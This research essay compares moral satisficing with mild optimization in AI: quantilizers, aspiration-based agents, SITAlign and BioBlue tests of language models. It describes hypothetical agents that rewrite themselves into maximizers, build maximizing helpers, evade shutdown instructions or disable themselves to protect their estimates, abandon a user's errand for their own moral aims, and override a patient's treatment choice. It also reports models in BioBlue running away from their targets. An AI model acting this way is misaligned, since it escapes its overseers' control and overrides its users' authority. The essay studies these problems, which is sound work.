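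The 2011 essay claims that a threshold agent able to modify itself can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's in the same position, because it never passes up a better option. If the agent's plan for reaching the threshold is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the easiest course may be to rewrite itself and leave the rest to the resulting maximizer. An agent that can't change its own code could build a maximizing helper, which might keep maximizing after the agent was satisfied.

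A reader's comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 to get 10, so she would expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9.

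Sally could also reach 9 without rewriting herself, by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. Armstrong answers that such an agent already behaves like a maximizer. That is true on the game show, where only the best strategy is good enough, but with a threshold of 8.5 she could plan to accept the 9. A threshold agent has to act like a maximizer when its threshold is as high as the best result it can achieve. When an ordinary plan meets the threshold, becoming a maximizer is only one of many acceptable options, so Armstrong goes too far in concluding that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

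A designer could remove the uncertainty about what the agent will do by having it maximize its chance of reaching the threshold. This is the step-shaped utility function again, with its step at ten paperclips. But then the agent may never stop. After making ten paperclips, it might be 99.9 percent sure that it counted correctly, and a recount might raise that to 99.99 percent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such an agent would never be completely certain of success, so it could keep acquiring resources to reduce its remaining doubt. Asking for exactly ten paperclips doesn't help, because the agent can still recount them.

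A small penalty for each action would stop the recounts. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds only 0.0009 to the agent's expected utility, so it wouldn't recount if the penalty were 0.001. But the designer would have to set a suitable penalty for everything the agent might do, including what it might do to people, and that brings back the problem of writing down what people care about. Armstrong instead considers requiring the agent never to let its expected score fall below the threshold. He thinks it would then blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new evidence could lower its estimate.

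### What the power-seeking theorem covers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem that applies to satisficers as well as maximizers. In the paper's sense, an agent seeks power when it keeps many options open, for example by staying alive. The paper illustrates the theorem with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. The maximizer picks the outcome worth 10, while the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

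| Utility of dying | Number of assignments | Maximizer's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die under two of the six assignments, and is never more likely to die. In general, one set of outcomes may contain n copies of another, just as the two fruits amount to two copies of the single death. For any utility function, at least n times as many ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes then make a satisficer favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. Staying alive and keeping resources usually lead to more outcomes than dying or giving them up, so satisficers tend to stay alive and keep resources.

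This result is weaker than it may sound. Averaged over the six assignments, the maximizer and the satisficer each survive two thirds of the time, but so does an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random. The theorem also covers agents that try to minimize their utility. It counts reassignments of utility, not the objectives that developers are likely to choose, and it assumes that the satisficer picks at random among final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a random destination. A satisficer that chose among ordinary short actions would be more like the driver who turns the wheel at random.

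The theorem refutes the idea that an agent stops seeking power just because it accepts what is good enough. *The Veto Variable* limits its argument about agents' incentives to manage human overrides to maximizers and near-maximizers, but it also warns against assuming that all satisficers are exempt. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency to seek power for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. That would include aiming at an exact score, for example by picking at random among outcomes worth exactly 5. A designer who wants to avoid the tendency has to make the agent consider something other than its score.

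### Aiming at a value instead of a minimum

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research with about 15 part-time volunteers, designs agents that aim at a target level. Each agent is given an aspiration, which is a value or range to hit, and has no preference for exceeding it. For example, a climate-managing system might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output. The team rejects ordinary satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective function on which more is better, and so remains exposed to Goodhart's law. For instance, a goal of at least 26 apples allows an agent to buy every apple in town, which a target of exactly 26 would rule out.

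In the simplest version, the agent's expected total has to equal a single number. That requirement alone isn't safe, because an agent could hit any achievable target by flipping a weighted coin and then either maximizing or minimizing the total. If its task was to restore the climate of 1800, it might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that gave the right temperature on average.

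The team's algorithm looks for more moderate ways to reach the target. It assumes that the agent has a model of the world that predicts how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. Working backward from the end of the task, the agent first computes the lowest and highest expected totals that each situation and each action allow. It then repeats these steps until the task is finished:

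1. For each available action, it takes its current aspiration as the aspiration for that action, or the nearest value the action allows.
2. It picks two candidate actions, one with an aspiration no higher than its current one and one with an aspiration no lower.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of their aspirations equal the current one.
4. When it sees the new situation, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals.

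In one example, a household robot shops for apples. It can stay home, walk to the market, or take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its target is to bring home 3.5 apples on average over many weeks.

| First action | Expected apples it allows | Aspiration at the market | Apples brought home |
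|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3.5 | 3 (chance 5/6) or 6 (chance 1/6) |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 5.25 | 0 (1/3), 3 (1/6) or 6 (1/2) |
| Stay home | 0 | None | 0 |

A target of 3.5 is three quarters of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot takes the bus and arrives in time, its new aspiration is therefore three quarters of the way from 3 to 6, which is 5.25. If it arrives too late, its aspiration is 0. The average is 2/3 × 5.25 = 3.5, which matches the target. With a target of 2.5, the robot might consider only walking and staying home. Walking brings at least 3 apples, so it would walk with probability 5/6 and, if it walked, buy one pack.

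Heitzig's team proved that the expected total equals the starting aspiration if the world model is correct and the aspiration lies within the achievable range. The random choice in the third step and the rescaling in the fourth both preserve the average. The proof works backward from the last step of the task to the first. It assumes that the number of situations is finite and that the agent never returns to one it has left.

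The guarantee covers only the average, so it does not distinguish walking from taking the bus. Both bring home 3.5 apples on average, but the robot that takes the bus returns with nothing a third of the time. The team sees this freedom to choose between actions as the main advantage of aspirations, since the agent can use it to act safely. It hopes to find criteria that depend very little on human values, such as how much an action changes the environment, how unfamiliar the behavior is, and how much power the agent gains to alter the world drastically. The whole approach depends on whether such criteria can keep the agent safe. A limit on overall change might not prevent the agent from killing one person, for example, because that changes only a tiny part of the world.

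Aspirations only partly answer the objections to threshold agents. A robot that turned itself into an apple maximizer would usually miss its target by bringing home too many apples, but it could still flip a coin between maximizing and doing nothing. Sally would have to hold out for 10 paperclips even if she aimed at exactly 9, because 9 is the highest expected total she can achieve. The team also leaves aside, for now, how to stop an agent from causing others to maximize. Because the target is an expected total, the robot gains nothing from endlessly recounting its apples, but adding a criterion that favored the most predictable result would give it a reason to recount them.

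Another difficulty arises when an action's range doesn't include the current aspiration. The action then gets an aspiration at the edge of its range, and an agent that chooses it has to maximize or minimize from then on. Designers can avoid this by computing the ranges from two moderate reference policies instead of the most extreme ones.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues extended the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might need to buy ten apples and oranges in total, for at most one euro each. The user specifies which combinations of expected totals for apples, oranges and cost are acceptable, and the agent never merges the three into one score.

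With several quantities, the achievable totals form a shape with many corners instead of a simple range. Dima and colleagues approximate this shape by a simplex (a triangle for two quantities, a tetrahedron for three), with one reference policy at each corner. As the agent moves to a new situation, it shifts the set of acceptable totals and shrinks it if necessary so that it still fits. The target is certain to remain achievable if some acceptable combination of totals lies inside the first simplex. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, so the method could work in fairly large environments. But it needs an accurate model of the environment, which a real-world agent would have to learn.

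### Learning to hit a target

Before the team turned to planning, it tried to build aspirations into Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns how much total reward to expect after each action. In 2023 an intern working with Heitzig developed several versions. The simplest uses a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent picks the action with the highest expected total, at λ = 0 it picks the one with the lowest, and in between it aims for a total between the two. But λ doesn't reliably predict the result. In one small environment where the maximum was 20, the expected total was 20λ², so an agent with λ = 0.5 averaged 5 rather than 10.

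The intern then gave the agent a target for the total. One way to update the target is to subtract each reward as it arrives, but this can leave the agent with a target it can't reach. Suppose the target is 10 and the first action is equally likely to bring 15 or 1. After a reward of 15, the agent would need −5 more, which may be impossible. After a reward of 1, it can get the remaining 9. If it gets nothing more after the 15, its total averages 12.5 instead of 10. Rescaling the target, as the planning algorithm does, avoids this in theory by setting targets for the two cases that keep the average total at 10.

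In practice, rescaling was less stable than subtraction. The tests used a small boat-racing game, an empty grid that the agent had to cross, and repeated choices among slot machines. On the slot machines, the rescaling agent at first underestimated how much reward it could get. It took the most rewarding actions early in each round and overshot its target. Later in training, it learned to avoid reward toward the end of a round to bring its total back down. An agent that behaves like this can have the right average while acting like a maximizer half the time, which would defeat the purpose of giving it a target.

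A later version trained the upper and lower estimates separately. With a million training steps instead of 100,000, rescaling did as well as subtraction on the slot machines and in the boat race, but this version still did poorly on the empty grid. A good explanation is that an agent aiming at a target needs accurate estimates of how much each action yields, while a maximizer only needs to learn which action is best. Heitzig's team found that planning with a given world model worked much better, but an agent that isn't given a model would still have to learn one.

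Other researchers use aspirations to help an agent learn which action has the highest average reward. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average reward minus the aspiration. The agent then picks the action with the highest score. Suppose an agent has used machine A for 80 percent of its trials, with an average reward of 0.6, and machine B for 20 percent, with an average of 0.4. If its aspiration is 0.5, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so it stays with A. If its aspiration is 0.7, A scores −0.08 and B −0.06, so it tries B. An unmet aspiration thus makes the agent explore. Under certain conditions, its total loss compared with always choosing the best action stays finite. But the rule does not discourage the agent from exceeding its aspiration, so it does not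 address over-optimization.

### Thresholds for a language model's answers

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to language models. Developers often want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and they have a separate reward model for each quality. The paper's method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward while requiring the others to reach a threshold. The language model needs no further training, so a user can change the threshold from one task to the next.

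The idea came from a small test of harmlessness scores, which ran from −36 to 0. Among answers that scored −12 or higher, GPT-4 judged over 90 percent to be harmless. If −12 is nearly always good enough, there is little point in giving up helpfulness for a higher score.

SITAlign builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes ten likely tokens and estimates the rewards that the finished answer would earn if it continued with each of them. It then chooses a token with probability

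baseline(token) × exp((helpfulness + w × harmlessness) / β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the pull toward the baseline model and Z is a scaling factor, as in the formula for training with a KL penalty. The weight w depends on the threshold. If the expected harmlessness is already −9, the threshold of −12 has no effect and w is 0. If it is −15, w has to be large enough to raise it to −12. Finding the exact weight at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation.

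The main comparison is with MOD, which maximizes a weighted average of the rewards. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's and counted how often the method's answers won or tied. The threshold was set so that SITAlign's answers won or tied on the secondary quality half the time.

| Data | Reward to maximize | Reward with a threshold | SITAlign's gain over MOD on the first reward |
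|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 22.3% |
| Anthropic-HH | Helpfulness | Humor | About 10% |

MOD did better on the rewards with a threshold, as expected, because it continues to optimize them. Raising SITAlign's threshold improved the secondary quality and reduced helpfulness, but the improvement leveled off at high thresholds. This supports the claim that a very high harmlessness score adds little. It is weaker evidence that the answers are safe enough, because winning or tying half the time only compares them with the baseline model's. The threshold also applies to an average over possible answers, so a particular answer can fall well below it.

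*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing can reduce over-optimization. It may do so for the secondary rewards, because SITAlign stops pushing them toward extreme scores, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong. But SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, limited only by a penalty for moving away from the baseline model. If the helpfulness model overrates long, confident answers, a threshold for harmlessness won't correct that. Someone could test this by gradually reducing β, the weight on the penalty, and checking whether people's ratings of the answers eventually fall while the helpfulness score keeps rising.

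### Whether language models can hold a target

Animals have to keep quantities such as body temperature within a range, which biologists call homeostasis. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving AI systems internal variables with preferred ranges and a penalty for leaving them. A language model could also get such a target from a plain instruction, without any special algorithm. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could follow such an instruction.

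In the easiest task, the model had to keep a number close to a target. At each step it could add any amount, and then the number changed randomly by between −5 and +3. These random changes lowered the number by 1 on average, so the model needed to add only about 1 per step. It earned a point for each unit it added, but whenever the number was more than 10 away from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance. The model saw these rewards separately, along with the full history of its actions. Each model played ten rounds of 100 steps, and both models mostly succeeded.

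The models often failed when they had to keep two numbers near their targets, even though the numbers were independent. In one round, GPT-4o mini kept the first number within about ten of its target but began adding more and more to the second. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the second number was 10,984 too high. It gained 325 points for that addition and lost almost 110,000 for the excess. In another round, the same model held both numbers near their targets for about 40 steps. The second number then started to climb and finished 227 too high.

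In a different task with no upper limit, the model could divide ten units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns from each and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave everything to one total. It ended with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. A reminder to balance the two improved performance but didn't prevent every failure.

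Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble runaway optimization. They suggest that training may have given the models a tendency to maximize under uncertainty, and that a model may also simply continue the pattern of its earlier answers. The second explanation better fits the most extreme round, in which GPT-4o mini's additions rose by exactly five at a time, to 310, 315, 320 and 325. Each addition made its reward much worse, so a maximizer that predicted the rewards correctly would have stopped adding.

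The published examples were selected to illustrate kinds of failure, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each kind occurred. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 would do. The results do show that a model can understand a target, keep to it for dozens of steps and then stop, which a short test would miss.

Developers can use components outside the language model to keep an agent at its target level. In *Mimir* (2026), a system that controls irrigation, a language model only proposes how to water the crops. A physical simulation predicts the results, a fixed procedure ranks a limited set of options, and a separate safety check makes the final decision. If the language model began proposing more and more water, the rest of the system could reject those proposals.

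## Whether the moral arguments carry over to AI systems

Moral satisficers and designers of mild optimizers both accept less than the best available result, but they limit different things for different reasons. Few authors in either group discuss the other's proposals, so the comparison in the table is mostly inference.

| | Moral satisficing | Mild optimization |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How much morality requires of an agent | How far a system goes in pursuing its objective |
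| Why | Requiring the best would ask too much, or good enough is simply enough | The objective may be wrong |
| Standard | A level of good or a level of burden | Usually ordinary behavior, sometimes a target level |
| A plainly better option | The agent may always choose it | The system may pass it over or seldom choose it |

Satisficing consequentialism lets the flood volunteer settle for plan B but never forbids plan A. A machine that always took the top option would therefore comply with the theory, which gives a designer no reason to prevent this. By contrast, a quantilizer can make the top option rare, and an agent with an aspiration has no preference for exceeding it. A moral theory would directly support these designs only if it implied that doing too much good can be wrong, but even Slote let the house seller accept a higher price.

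### Agents without burdens

Chappell and Weber permit people to do less than the best because doing the best can be too burdensome. Neither applies his rule to machines, but both rules have implications for them. If nothing takes a machine any effort, every alternative falls within Chappell's effort ceiling, so only the best act is permissible. Chappell calls a best act that involves no burden "outright obligatory." Weber forbids an option whenever a better one is equally or less burdensome, so such a machine must also choose the best option, whatever the ratio of good to burden. Scheffler's prerogative lets agents give extra weight to their own sacrifices, but it makes no difference to a machine that sacrifices nothing, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero.

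Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, describes what a machine without such permissions might do. In the scenario, philosophers have discovered the correct moral theory, and engineers have built it into every AI agent. The Jones family sends an agent to do the weekly shopping, and it never returns. The theory requires agents without moral standing to help the people in greatest need before running errands for the relatively privileged, so all the agents are building wells and weaving mosquito nets.

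Baum argues that moral agreement wouldn't settle what users or the law may expect of a machine. He doesn't say the moral theory is consequentialist, but a maximizing theory could easily have the same result, as could Chappell's rule or Weber's. A human shopper could object that she can't be expected to give up her whole life to dig wells, but a robot couldn't make that objection because it has no life to give up.

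Machines use electricity and wear out, but their owners bear those costs, and a consequentialist has already counted them in the outcome. An AI system with welfare of its own might have real burdens, and the rules would then allow it some freedom. But it would be perverse to build machines that suffer just to reduce their moral obligations.

In *The possibilities of machine morality*, Pengelly (2023) also concludes that permissions of this kind don't easily extend to machines, because human limits determine what people can reasonably expect of one another and machines don't share those limits. If a machine could go beyond its duty at all, the idea would need a very different justification. Pengelly adds that we don't understand machine agency well enough to blame a machine effectively, which is a further problem for Chappell's rule because it ties the effort ceiling to blame.

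By contrast, *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends satisficing for machines. It argues that human agents have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as human agents. To defend the second premise, it considers whether machines might have an extra duty to defer to human judgment, and rejects this because people are prejudiced. This doesn't answer the argument from burdens, because even if humans and machines share a duty to do good, that duty could require more of an agent that finds nothing hard.

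The paper can avoid this problem because it doesn't base satisficing on burdens. It counts a decision as adequate if it makes some people happier and nobody unhappier, and a machine can apply that test as well as a person can. But the paper also says that a doctor should leave Paul in tolerable pain if Peter needs the medication to survive, even though Paul loses out. It assumes that agents should prefer whatever they can expect to have the best overall consequences, and it concludes that machines will have only the duty "to produce the greatest good," which is a duty to maximize. Its reasons for trusting machines, such as their speed and freedom from favoritism, are also reasons to expect them to maximize better than people do.

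Other work on consequentialism for machines is also divided. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) presents a formal model of agents with several irreducible values and classes it as closest to satisficing consequentialism. It traces satisficing to the demandingness objection, though that objection is about demands on people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute instead defines consequentialism as maximizing and impartial, which excludes satisficing.

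### Burdens on users and bystanders

A designer could try to count the user's burdens instead of the machine's. If a man is free to spend $100 on shoes, it seems permissible for his assistant, whether a person or a program, to order them for him. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes attorneys and personal assistants, who represent their clients and have a special duty to act as the client would, from doctors and travel agents, who do not. A program that represents its user could plausibly share the user's freedom to do less than the best, though this extension is an inference.

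Even if the user's burdens count, the Joneses' robot might still have to leave the family's shopping to help others. Suppose the shopping is worth 2 units of welfare to the family, and the robot could do 100 units of good for others in the same time. Helping the others would do 98 more units of good than shopping and burden the family by 2, a ratio of 49. If Weber's level is set at 5, the ratio exceeds it, so the robot would have to help the others.

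A better complaint for the Joneses is that the robot is theirs and they sent it out for groceries. This appeals to their authority over the robot, not to the size of their loss. Baum likewise treats the user's intent as a separate source of expectations, alongside morality, safety and the law. A designer who accepted this argument would restrict the robot to its errand, but the robot could still do the errand as well as possible.

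Counting bystanders' burdens instead of the machine's has a worse result. Chappell's rule allows people to take on more than the ceiling requires, which is why the volunteer may choose plan A. If the burdens were those of bystanders, the same permission would let a machine impose any burden on them, provided that no equally or less burdensome act did more good. The rule would then permit a surgical robot to kill one patient and use the organs to save five.

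To protect the patient, the designer would have to forbid burdens above the ceiling, instead of merely not requiring them. That would be a constraint against harming people, which an act-consequentialist could accept as a safeguard but not as a basic moral principle. It also wouldn't make the machine moderate in other ways, since the machine could still maximize within the constraint.

### From a ranking to a choice

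Scalar consequentialism doesn't depend on burdens, so it applies as easily to a machine as to a person. But a machine that has its ranking still needs a selection rule, as the help line did. With the flood plans worth 100, 90, 60 and 0, three possible rules are:

- Always take the top plan, for an average value of 100.
- Pick each plan with a probability proportional to its value, for an average of 86.8.
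- Pick any plan at random, for an average of 62.5.

All three selection rules are compatible with the same ranking, so any moderation comes from the rule. Scalar consequentialism also ranks the choice of rule, because installing a rule is an act and the theory ranks acts by their results. If the values are correct and the rules take the same resources to run, the best machine to build is the one that always chooses the top-ranked plan. The theory doesn't require an engineer to build that machine, but it gives no reason to prefer a milder one.

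People can manage with only a ranking of options because they have other motives. A volunteer who is told that plan A is 10 points better than plan B can weigh that against her wish to sleep. A program has nothing to weigh against the ranking unless its designers or its training supply something.

Knoks and Slavkovik find the same gap in reinforcement learning. A reward can make one step better than another, but they think a step most naturally counts as right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most in total. An unrewarding step can therefore be right, much as a painful injection can be part of the best treatment. This standard depends on both the rewards and what they call an "implicit call to maximize." Without that call, the rewards still rank the policies but don't determine which one is right.

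Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss "Cake or Death," a toy problem by Abel and colleagues. A machine doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but it can ask a companion. In one state, baking earns a reward of 1, and in the other, killing earns 3. The best policy is to ask first and then do whatever the answer favors. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, on this model, killing the three people is morally right in the second state. A scalar consequentialist could refuse to call it right, but the machine would still kill them because its rewards and selection rule would be the same.

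Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, change how acts are ranked instead of adding a threshold. In standard decision theory, an act with the highest expected utility is always permissible. If a machine can finish its task only by evading an instruction to shut down, and finishing has the higher utility, then evading the instruction is permissible. Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction lexical priority. The machine first compares acts by whether they obey it and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience.

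In theory, a machine that puts shutdown instructions ahead of its task could be both useful and willing to shut down, although this priority is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. The machine would still pursue its task as hard as it could. If the score for the task were wrong, its obedience would help only if somebody noticed the problem and told it to shut down in time.

Benavoli and colleagues also want machines to allow for options that people can't compare. Someone forced to choose between two such options may choose differently on different days, and a machine built to assume that she has a complete ranking will treat her as irrational. But a machine that leaves the options unranked needs a further rule to choose between them, just as a satisficer does.

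### Error as a reason for moderation

A designer who uses mild optimization limits how hard an AI system pursues its objective because the objective may be wrong, and she hopes the limit will produce more true value. This justification doesn't depend on burdens on the agent. Pettit's thesis A allows such a policy, so she doesn't need to defend Slote's stronger claim that good enough is reason enough.

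Philosophers disagree much less about this kind of moderation. Tucker reports a consensus that people who don't know all their options may choose the best one they are aware of, provided it is good enough. The designer of a mild optimizer may instead know the options but not what they are really worth. Tucker would probably call her choice motivated submaximization, not satisficing.

If a designer moderates an AI's objective because the objective may be wrong, the designer should relax the limit as the objective becomes more accurate, as in Gillen's calculation of the best q. A moral satisficer wouldn't change her threshold for this reason, since she would permit plan B even if she were certain what every plan was worth.

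Mild optimization also has a drawback that moral satisficing doesn't. Marklund and colleagues contrast consequentialist objectives with deontological ones, which score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. They think the great promise of superintelligence depends on consequentialist objectives, because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A quantilizer mixes the two kinds of objective, since it partly imitates people. The more closely a system has to follow ordinary behavior, the less likely it is to find such a cure, though a satisficing morality would permit it.

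### A medical assistant with three treatments

Suppose an AI assistant chooses treatments for chronic back pain. It scores each treatment by its expected pain relief in the first month. A strong drug scores 95, a standard drug 85 and an exercise program 50, and any score of at least 80 is good enough. For similar patients, doctors prescribe the strong drug 2 percent of the time, the standard drug 68 percent and exercise 30 percent.

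In one version of the case, the strong drug is addictive. Its score doesn't account for this, and the drug's true value to the patient is only 20. In the other version, the drug isn't addictive and all the scores are correct. The assistant gets the same scores in both versions.

| Selection rule | Chance of the strong drug | Average value if it is addictive | Average value if the scores are correct |
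|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top score | 100% | 20 | 95 |
| Toss a coin between the treatments that score at least 80 | 50% | 52.5 | 90 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.1 | 20% | 72 | 87 |
| Of the treatments that score at least 80, take the one doctors prescribe most | 0% | 85 | 85 |

If the strong drug is addictive, each of the moderate rules protects patients, but the coin toss protects them least. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* would allow a coin toss, because its imaginary medical agent, HedonMed, finds all the satisficing options and acts on any one of them. The quantilizer and the rule that follows doctors' habits do better because doctors seldom prescribe the strong drug. This protection depends on the doctors' judgment. If they gave the strong drug to 68 percent of patients and the standard drug to 2 percent, as might happen before anyone recognized the danger, both rules would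 always choose the strong drug.

If the scores are correct, following doctors' habits deprives every patient of 10 points of relief for nothing, which is the kind of loss Bradley objected to. Chappell's and Weber's rules would both forbid it, since the better drug is no harder for the assistant to prescribe.

HedonMed might also refuse the strong drug to a patient who asked for it. According to the paper, "The duty to respect autonomy is satisfied whenever welfare is satisficed." Taken literally, this would let the machine insist on the standard drug because it was good enough. The paper counts a feeling of control as part of welfare, so a refusal might sometimes leave the patient's welfare below the level that counts as good enough, but probably not every time a patient wanted something better.

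The assistant's scores can't show which version of the case it is in, so its designer has to estimate how likely the error is. If the chance that the strong drug is addictive is p, its expected value is

20p + 95(1 − p) = 95 − 75p.

The strong drug's expected score is higher than the standard drug's 85 when p is below about 13 percent. At 5 percent, patients given the standard drug instead score about 6 points lower on average, while at 30 percent they score 12.5 points higher. An assistant that knew p could do the same calculation and choose correctly by maximizing the expected score. A rule that limits the assistant is useful when its designers don't trust it to estimate p.

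Averages also don't show how the quantilizer treats particular people. It would give the strong drug to one patient in five, chosen at random, even if all five had the same symptoms and history. Its guarantee limits use of the strong drug to ten times the rate at which doctors prescribe it. That is useful to a hospital worried about total harm, but it doesn't justify exposing that patient to the risk rather than one of the other four.

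Checking the score may be better than any of these rules. Suppose p is 20 percent and a specialist can find out whether the strong drug is addictive. Always prescribing the strong drug has an expected value of 80, and always prescribing the standard drug has a value of 85. Consulting the specialist first, and prescribing the strong drug only if it isn't addictive, has an expected value of 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 95 = 93. The assistant should therefore consult the specialist unless doing so lowers the value by more than 8 points.

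If no specialist is available, the assistant can still explain both drugs to the patient. She may prefer the standard drug even if the strong one has the higher expected value, and she is entitled to settle for less relief. But *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* doesn't classify doctors as their patients' representatives, so an assistant in a doctor's role shouldn't choose less relief for her without asking.
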